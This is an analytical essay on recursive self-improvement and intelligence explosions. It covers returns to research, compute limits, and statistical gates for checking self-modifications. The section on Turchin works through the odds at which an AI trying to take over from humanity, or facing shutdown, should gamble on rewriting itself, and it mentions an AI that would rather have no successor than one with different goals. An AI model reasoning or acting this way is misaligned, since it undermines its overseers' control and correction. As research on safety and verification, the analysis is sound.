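Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. The remaining problems are also harder, which divides the pace by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth is a steady exponential, and if λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. Even an accelerating loop would probably settle into steady growth once its generation time reached a minimum, as Ord expects.

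This condition depends only on the ratio λ/β, which can be calculated from records of past growth. If efficiency doubled 1.5 times while research labour doubled once, the ratio is 1.5. Economists call this ratio the return to research, and the loop accelerates if it is above 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from such estimates, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI can do all AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden also took into account the size of the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, compares published estimates of the returns in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds his own. The first two columns of the table come from his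 comparison, and the last two are calculated from the equation above with λ = 0.75.

| Evidence | Return, λ/β | Length of each doubling, as a multiple of the last | Efficiency gain that makes progress 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 0.78 | 680-fold |
| Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 0.90 | 3 million-fold |
| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 0.97 | 10^20-fold |
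| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.11 | Never |

A return of 1.07 meets the condition for acceleration, but software surely can't become 10^20 times as efficient, so in practice this growth would look like a steady exponential. Chan and colleagues use returns between 1.2 and 1.9, and calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation if nothing else got in the way. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Under the simple equation, this tenfold rise is much more plausible at the top of their range than at the bottom.

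Such a loop would multiply the amount of AI labour without making any AI more intelligent. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a series of systems in which each can make a comparable improvement with less work than the one before. Progress that speeds up only because people put more total work into it doesn't count. With a fixed stock of chips, a doubling that takes less time also takes less computation, so a loop with λ above β would still meet this definition. A developer that speeds up only by buying chips would not.

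### Same weights or new weights

A developer can make an AI researcher cheaper to run by using the same weights more efficiently or by training a different model, usually a smaller one, that gets the same test scores. The first approach, which includes faster kernels and better scheduling of requests, doesn't change which token the AI chooses next, except when the top candidates are nearly tied.

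A new model with the same scores may still be worse at some tasks, so the loop avoids this risk only to the extent that it relies on faster code for running the same weights.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of efficiency gains that came without retraining. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth, but none separates gains that needed retraining from gains that didn't. The most relevant one tracks the computing needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After allowing for better hardware, this fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. But the figure is based on the prices of whichever open models reached the score, so it includes gains from new models as well as from more efficient ways to run a model. The other three estimates concern the computing needed to train a model, so all the gains they measure came with new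 weights.

Gains from faster code seem likely to run out early. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that a kernel already running at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed, while some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. They also expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as running existing models more efficiently, and least in designing new architectures. They give no data for this, but it fits with the fact that checking whether outputs match is easier than judging new ones. AIs may therefore first find and exhaust the gains that need the least checking.

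Costs that AI researchers don't reduce also limit the benefit. If an AI's running cost is the sum of two parts, and AI researchers make one nearly free, the total still can't fall below the other. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt", an acceleration that stalls unless AI also begins to improve the part that limits it.

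For a rough estimate of the size of such a spurt, suppose that faster code could cut the compute needed to run a fixed set of weights tenfold, which is probably generous. At an improvement rate of 3.2-fold a year, the developer would reach that limit in two years, or sooner if the loop accelerated. It would then have ten times as many AI researchers, and their research would go 2.5 times as fast if λ is 0.4 and 5.6 times as fast if λ is 0.75. After that, the loop would need new weights to continue.

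New weights may bring smaller gains than the historical record suggests, because the developer's chips are fixed. One of the four estimates in Tadepalli's pool comes from researchers who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year, for the rest. If most innovations help only in larger training runs, AI researchers without more chips could quickly run short of useful ones.

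Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation. Developers were buying more chips every year, so they may have looked only for methods that work at large scale. In that case, a developer that stopped growing might find plenty of methods that work at its current scale. Nobody will know whether this is right until a developer does a lot of research with a fixed amount of compute.

### A thousand students and one Alec Radford

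The equation above adds all research labour into a single number, so enough weak researchers always equal one strong researcher. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a first-year computer science student counts for a thousandth of Radford, the equation treats 1,000 students as his equal. Some work may be beyond the students, however many there are, and the same may be true of copies of an AI.

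He therefore models AI research as many different tasks. AI can do a share α of them, which he calls capability, and people must do the rest. Efficiency is the output that a unit of computing yields on the tasks AI can do. The tasks are complements, meaning that more work on one can only partly make up for too little on another. If L is the number of human researchers, then even unlimited copies of the AI can't raise total research capacity above

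L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. At σ = 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, which gives these ceilings, relative to the same people working without AI:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Research capacity with unlimited copies | Pace of progress if λ = 0.4 | Pace of progress if λ = 0.75 |
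|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 62 | 5.2 | 22 |
| 90% | 366 | 10.6 | 84 |

These ceilings depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling on capacity is 2 with σ = 0 and 59 with σ = 0.83, the ends of the range that Tadepalli considers. But for any σ below 1, the ceiling is fixed. AI researchers whose ability stays the same can speed up research a great deal without starting an explosion, because α never rises.

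Greater capability without greater efficiency also fails to produce an explosion. An AI that learns to do more tasks has to spread the same chips over all of them, so its total labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. An explosion needs both a growing population of AI researchers and a shrinking list of tasks that only people can do.

Eth and Davidson's argument starts from AIs that can do all of AI research. No human-only tasks then remain, so the ceiling disappears. Tadepalli accepts that his model doesn't suit that case. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about the period before full automation, when AI still can't do some tasks.

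His model also keeps part of the assumption he criticises. Within a single task, he treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI that chooses experiments badly can make up for it by working more cheaply. He finds this easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. The assumption seems right for writing code, where a program can reject failed attempts. It is harder to accept for choosing what to investigate, because there may be no test for finding the best of a thousand mediocre plans.

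### How close the estimates come to an explosion

Tadepalli turns his two conditions into two returns, both of which must exceed 1.

The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, based on his four pooled estimates, and that research labour grows about 2.4-fold a year, based on staff numbers at AI companies. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

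The capability return depends on how fast the human-only share shrinks, which nobody observes directly. He infers it from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For leading models this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to better software. From the spread of lengths among METR's 96 tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. This gives a return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

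The capability return is the weaker estimate, though it looks safely above 1. The estimate assumes that an AI company's work is spread over short and long tasks in the same way as METR's tests. His central values for σ and for the spread of task lengths are also near the favourable end of their ranges. When he draws all the inputs at random from their ranges, the median capability return falls to 2.01.

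Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of these simulations. Only the capability return exceeds 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion.

Efficiency is the tighter constraint, with the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. This result depends less on those choices than the others do. Efficiency is also the less certain input, as the four estimates of its growth range from 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. If the central estimate is right, cutting the efficiency return by about 6% would rule out an explosion in his model.

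Counting research inputs differently is enough to do that. The 2.4-fold growth covers only staff, but AI companies' computing power has grown too, by about 3.3-fold a year according to a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's AI chips. If people and chips each made up half of the research input, the efficiency return would be about 0.9.

Most of this precision doesn't matter for AI researchers of constant ability. Their capability return is zero by definition, so an explosion requires AIs that can already do every research task or AIs that keep getting better. Improving the AIs means new weights, or at least a new harness, and either one brings competence risk.

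### Experiments that need chips

Research needs experiments as well as ideas. If extra AI researchers only wait for the same chips, like the astronomers waiting for a telescope in Yudkowsky's example, running them more cheaply does little to speed up research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, for instance by designing experiments more carefully.

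Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. If it is above 1, labour can replace computing well enough for the loop to accelerate whenever λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, the computing needed for experiments eventually holds the loop back, and the loop can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

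Their data give opposite results in two analyses. In the first, the elasticity is 2.58, so labour replaces computing easily. The second assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the leading models, and the elasticity is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, an elasticity of zero means that more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments near the size of the leading models.

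Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would distort the results only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

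The two sides also disagree about whether better algorithms can relieve the compute shortage. Eth and Davidson expect them to steadily reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so that progress can keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that better algorithms enlarge the leading models and the experiments in equal proportion, so a given stock of chips still runs the same number of large experiments.

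That reply is weaker if the developer stops trying to build a more capable model and only wants the present one to run on less compute. The target then stays fixed, so reducing the compute needed for training would allow more experiments. Work on kernels needs even less compute because the tests are short. Experiments therefore seem least likely to hold back gains that leave what the AI does unchanged, though these gains also have the lowest ceiling.

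### What AI companies report in 2026

AI companies already run a version of this loop. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must therefore have been below 1% at the start of the year. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic puts the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision at 26% in August, up from 1% in March.

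If AI could do only 26% of the tasks, unlimited copies of the same model could raise Anthropic's research capacity to about 2.2 times its level without AI, according to the ceiling formula. This estimate is rough because AI also helps people with the other 74%. Outsiders can't refine it because Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories but published only totals.

The budget gives another way to judge the loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research money efficiently, a 1% increase in one input raises research effort by that input's share of the budget. If running AI researchers takes 10% of the money, doubling their number for free raises research effort by only about 7%. So for AIs of constant ability, the loop accelerates only if

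(return to research) × (share of the budget that the savings make cheaper) > 1.

With a return of 1.07, the share has to exceed 93%. There are no public figures for what companies spend on running AI researchers. A generous assumption is that the savings also make every experiment cheaper, so that the whole computing budget counts. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of training leading models, so the share would be at most two-thirds, and the return times the share about 0.7. That product would rise as AI took over more of the work.

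Their own calculation is for a loop in which the AIs do get better. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and puts Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Opus 4.7. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is about 1, those points have to double research effort to produce the next doubling, so each point has to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

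The best available figure for the productivity gain per point is below the 15% threshold. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from such tools. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and reaching 15% would have taken a gain of about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but they say the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could cross the threshold in the near future.

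AI systems can now clearly do some research tasks. Anthropic cites a benchmark in which an AI must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. These gains come from better models, so they are weak evidence of what more copies of an unchanged model would do.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Ord doubts that coding is what limits AI research. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run, spot the important conceptual problems and invent new architectures, and he thinks AI has yet to show it can do these things. A large workforce of today's models might be enough to drive progress if it is mostly hill-climbing, a long series of small measurable improvements. If progress depends on rare creative ideas, more copies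 would help only to the extent that one of them might have such an idea.

Human code review has already begun to limit the loop. It has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Matched tests could replace much of that review for code only meant to run faster, but not for code meant to change what the next model learns.

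## When an AI should prefer a riskier change to its algorithm

As safe gains shrink, an AI, or the developer deciding for it, has to choose between a small safe gain and a larger risky one. The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real system.

### One more doubling or a better algorithm

Suppose λ is 0.5 and a developer has already doubled its hardware ten times. It pays 1,024 times as much as at the start and gets 32 times the output. An eleventh doubling would multiply output by 1.41. The developer could instead change the algorithm. The change doubles output if it works, but with probability p it contains a hidden fault that halves output. Compared with today, the expected output after the change is

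2(1 − p) + 0.5p = 2 − 1.5p.

This is more than 1.41 if p is below about 0.39, so even a change that goes wrong one time in three is the better choice. The extra hardware would also cost as much as all the hardware the developer runs now.

The threshold moves when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | The change wins if p is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 39% |
| λ = 0.4 | 45% |
| λ = 0.75 | 21% |
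| Developer notices the fault after one month of a year and restores the old version | 56% |
| Tests always catch the fault before release | 59% |
| The fault ends all output for good | 29% |
| The fault does damage worth 100 times the normal output | 0.6% |

The damage a fault can do matters far more than anything else in the table. A bug-fixing AI that gets worse without anyone noticing may leave thousands of bad repairs in its customers' software. A change of goals could also belong in the last row, since an AI that reasons as Salib expects would rather have no successor than one with different goals.

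A developer who notices the fault and restores the old version still loses the resources spent in the meantime, as Wu, Yin and colleagues point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025).

### Twenty changes in a row

If each change has a 5% chance of a hidden fault, the chance that twenty in a row all succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If a faulty change halves output instead of doubling it, a run with one fault ends with about 262,000 times the original output, a quarter of what a perfect run gives. Twenty doublings of hardware would give 1,024 times the output for a million times the cost. But if one fault is enough to ruin the AI, it has a 64% chance of ruin. For a 90% chance of twenty clean changes, the chance of a fault in each change has to be about 0.5%.

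Expected output is also a poor guide to a long series of gambles, because a few lucky runs pull up the average. At p = 0.3, each change multiplies expected output by 1.55, compared with 1.41 for the hardware. After twenty changes, the average output across runs is about 6,400 times the original, but a typical run, with 14 successes and 6 faults, reaches only 256 times. An AI that cares about the typical result should prefer the hardware unless p is below 0.25.

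The calculation also assumes that p stays the same, but a fault may make the AI worse at making the next change. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a self-modifying agent keeps its general guarantees of learning from data only if the complexity of the models it can reach has a fixed cap. An agent that keeps choosing more flexible models because they score better now could lose the guarantee that what it learns later will hold for new cases.

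### Cheap compute, threats and rivals

Cheap computing makes the risky change less attractive. Suppose one copy's hardware costs 5% of the value of its output, with λ still at 0.5. Starting from one copy, it pays to double the hardware seven times, but the eighth doubling costs more than the extra output is worth. If the price halves, it pays to double nine times. Each halving of the price therefore lets the AI double its hardware two more times before it faces the choice.

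A threat has the opposite effect. Turchin, in the March 2018 draft of *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, gives a rule for a risk-neutral AI that is trying to take over from humanity. It will not improve itself extensively if

p₁ > p₂ × p₃,

where p₁ is its chance of success as it is, p₂ its chance after extensive self-improvement, and p₃ the chance that self-improvement doesn't destroy it. If p₃ is 36%, as for twenty changes where any fault is fatal, an AI with a better than 36% chance today should leave itself alone. If its chance is only 5%, perhaps because its developers are about to shut it down, it should gamble whenever p₂ is above 14%. The rule leaves out safe gains, which could raise p₁ at little risk.

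Competition between developers affects this choice much as a threat does. Suppose a developer is overtaken if it only buys hardware or if its change is faulty, but stays ahead if the change succeeds. Being overtaken halves the value of its output, in addition to any loss from the fault itself. The threshold for p, the probability that the change is faulty, then rises from 39% to 74%.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where people discussed whether companies face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each party does better by starting. Some participants rejected the comparison. Conitzer's working group had to list the conditions under which starting would make sense, and its suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making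 sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the suggestions differed so widely because people had different outcomes in mind. That is a problem for any calculation like the one above, because people don't agree even roughly on how bad a fault would be.

### How well Turchin supports his claims

Turchin sorts the ways an AI could improve itself into levels such as hardware, learning, code, goals and the number of AIs. He calls gradual changes, such as more hardware or small fixes to code, "evolutionary", and radical changes to the architecture, goals or main algorithm "revolutionary". He expects a mature AI with no rivals to choose slow, safe changes, and a young AI that has to outpace its creators to be drawn to revolutionary ones. He also claims that returns at each level grow only logarithmically.

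Time pressure doesn't always favor riskier changes. The same paper says that an AI very short of time may postpone revolutions because they take long to prepare. An AI that expects a rival in two years has reason to take the risk, but one that will be shut down tomorrow has no time to build the new version. So an AI should prefer risky changes when its current abilities won't be enough and it still has time to prepare.

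Turchin is also inconsistent about where the gains in capability come from. He writes that revolutions produce most of them, but his table of guesses gives a factor of 100 for an AI that rewrites its own core and 1,000 to millions for one that gets more hardware. If the table were right, the AI would have little reason to risk rewriting its core until it could get no more hardware.

The evidence for logarithmic returns is weak, and he calls the claim "rather vague" himself. His main example is chess, where he estimates that a program's rating grows as log(log(log N)) with the number of processor cores N, so it almost stops growing. The records that Thompson and colleagues collected show a much steadier gain, but some of that gain comes from better algorithms, so the true return probably lies between the two.

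Despite these diminishing returns, he estimates a total gain of 2^30, or about a billion, by assuming that each of the 30 sublevels doubles the AI's ability and that the gains multiply. The evidence that gains multiply is a chess study with two levels, more cores and faster cores. Extending this result to 30 sublevels is a big leap, and some levels overlap, since specialised chips and better code partly remove the same waste. He then equates the billionfold gain with a billion humans, but if λ is 0.5, a billion people working in parallel produce only about 32,000 times as much as one person.

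His argument for slow changes is stronger than his numbers. An AI should usually take safe gains while they are easy to get, and the decision calculation supports this without an estimate of the total.

### Extra copies as checkers

More copies and higher speed can also make the risky change less risky. Tests on separate tasks can be split among copies with almost no loss, so a hundred times as many copies can run about a hundred times as many tests a day, even if they do only ten times as much research. The copies that judge a proposed successor can all run the old weights, so their judgment doesn't deteriorate as changes accumulate.

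Small improvements need very large tests. Turchin cites a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% advantage takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. His example of 5,050 wins to 4,950 is too weak to confirm an advantage, because a new program no better than the old one would do at least that well about 16% of the time. About 40,000 games would put the same advantage two standard errors from zero, and a thousand computers could play them in about six minutes.

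Wu and colleagues turn this kind of test into a rule for self-modification. They start from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful, but they accept statistical evidence instead of proof. The developer sets the acceptable chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't help. If that is 5%, the kth test may have at most a 0.05/[k(k+1)] chance of wrongly approving a change, which is 2.5% for the first test and about 0.05% for the tenth. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this rule and also accounts for the way a change can alter the tasks on which the AI is judged.

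They tried their rule on a small numerical problem, in which a program repeatedly chose how finely to calculate 36 integrals. When each change got only a quick screen, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that didn't help, and all of those runs adopted a harmful one. With full tests, no run adopted a change that didn't help. The full tests took about 8.9 times as many evaluations and raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7%. Under a stricter accuracy requirement, the quick screen made no mistakes and the extra tests gained nothing.

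A formula in the same paper gives a sufficient number of tests, though sharper methods need fewer. For a 90% chance of accepting a change that adds 10 percentage points, about 2,400 paired tests are enough on the first attempt. A change that adds one point needs 100 times as many, about 236,000. If the bug-fixing AI had to compare an old and a new version that closely, and each version took an hour per report, a thousand copies would need 20 days, or two days if they ran ten times as fast. By the twentieth attempt, the shrinking error allowance raises the number of tests by only about 70%. So most of the extra work of checking comes from improvements being smaller, and more copies can do that work.

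Testing a change can take much less time than training. In a real run, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, and the first proposed change passed with a gain of 11.9 points on 25,000 test images. The second had looked 0.4 points better in development, but the gain vanished in the test and the rule rejected it. That test took about half a minute, while training the candidates took 70 minutes.

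Faster copies of an AI could run long tests more often, which would help them catch faults that short tests miss. In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), Moser, Frolov and colleagues give the example of a benchmark with 20 tasks and a time limit. The first program solves every task, but too slowly to score. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to solve another. After ten accepted updates, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. A test with a longer time limit exposes the loss. They suggest keeping the ordinary tests short and running a longer one from time to time.

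### Where the checkers are blind

Copies of the designer share its blind spots, so adding more of them may only repeat a wrong verdict with greater confidence. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* gives a formula that can be used to estimate the effect. Suppose a gate screens a million proposed changes using a noisy score, the average scores of good and bad changes differ by one standard deviation, and the gate is allowed to accept one bad change on average. It can then accept at most about 87 good ones. By the same formula, 16 times as many tests would raise this limit to about 226,000 if the noise is independent from test to test. If half the variance comes from errors that all copies share, the limit never exceeds about 420, however many copies are used.

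Gates have another limit besides shared errors. Moser and colleagues prove that if programs can run without limit, no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof builds a program that runs the gate on itself, then does badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. This is a worst case, and time limits rule it out. Something similar could still happen if an AI proposes changes and its own copies judge them, since the proposer can predict the judges very well. The proof doesn't cover gates that consult people, but it also doesn't show that people would judge correctly.

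Possible losses on old tasks also limit which changes an AI can approve. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that fix some failures but may break things that used to work. Suppose the approval rule allows for a drop of up to 5 percentage points in success on tasks the AI already handles. An AI that succeeds 60% of the time could then lose 3 points overall, so its newly solved tasks have to add more than that. At a success rate of about 95%, the possible loss is as large as the most the AI could still gain, so the rule can't approve any change. More copies reduce the measurement error, which raises this limit a little. Raising it further requires direct evidence of what each change breaks.

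Conitzer makes a related point about goals. If people planned to have AI do all the research on keeping AI safe, creating that AI would be the last such work people do, so nobody outside it would be there to correct any mistake they made.

### Does the brake come off?

Conclusion B is true of the safe gains, because competence risk would hardly slow them. But a hardware takeoff has to wait for factories, and there is a limit to what copies of constant ability can achieve. Going far beyond human ability therefore almost certainly takes new algorithms or new weights. Those changes bring back competence risk, so the safe gains only delay the slowdown it causes.

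They also loosen it, because they leave the AI with far more computing for checks. But more computing can't shorten some checks, such as an outside judge's decision or a month of ordinary use. If every change needs that month, twenty changes take at least 20 months. If each change doubled output, output would still grow a million-fold in under two years, so takeoff might be very fast even with the month of checking. A developer with a rival close behind would be tempted to skip the month. If that raised the chance of a hidden fault from 0.5% to 5% per change, the chance that all twenty changes were free of hidden faults would fall from 90% to 36%.
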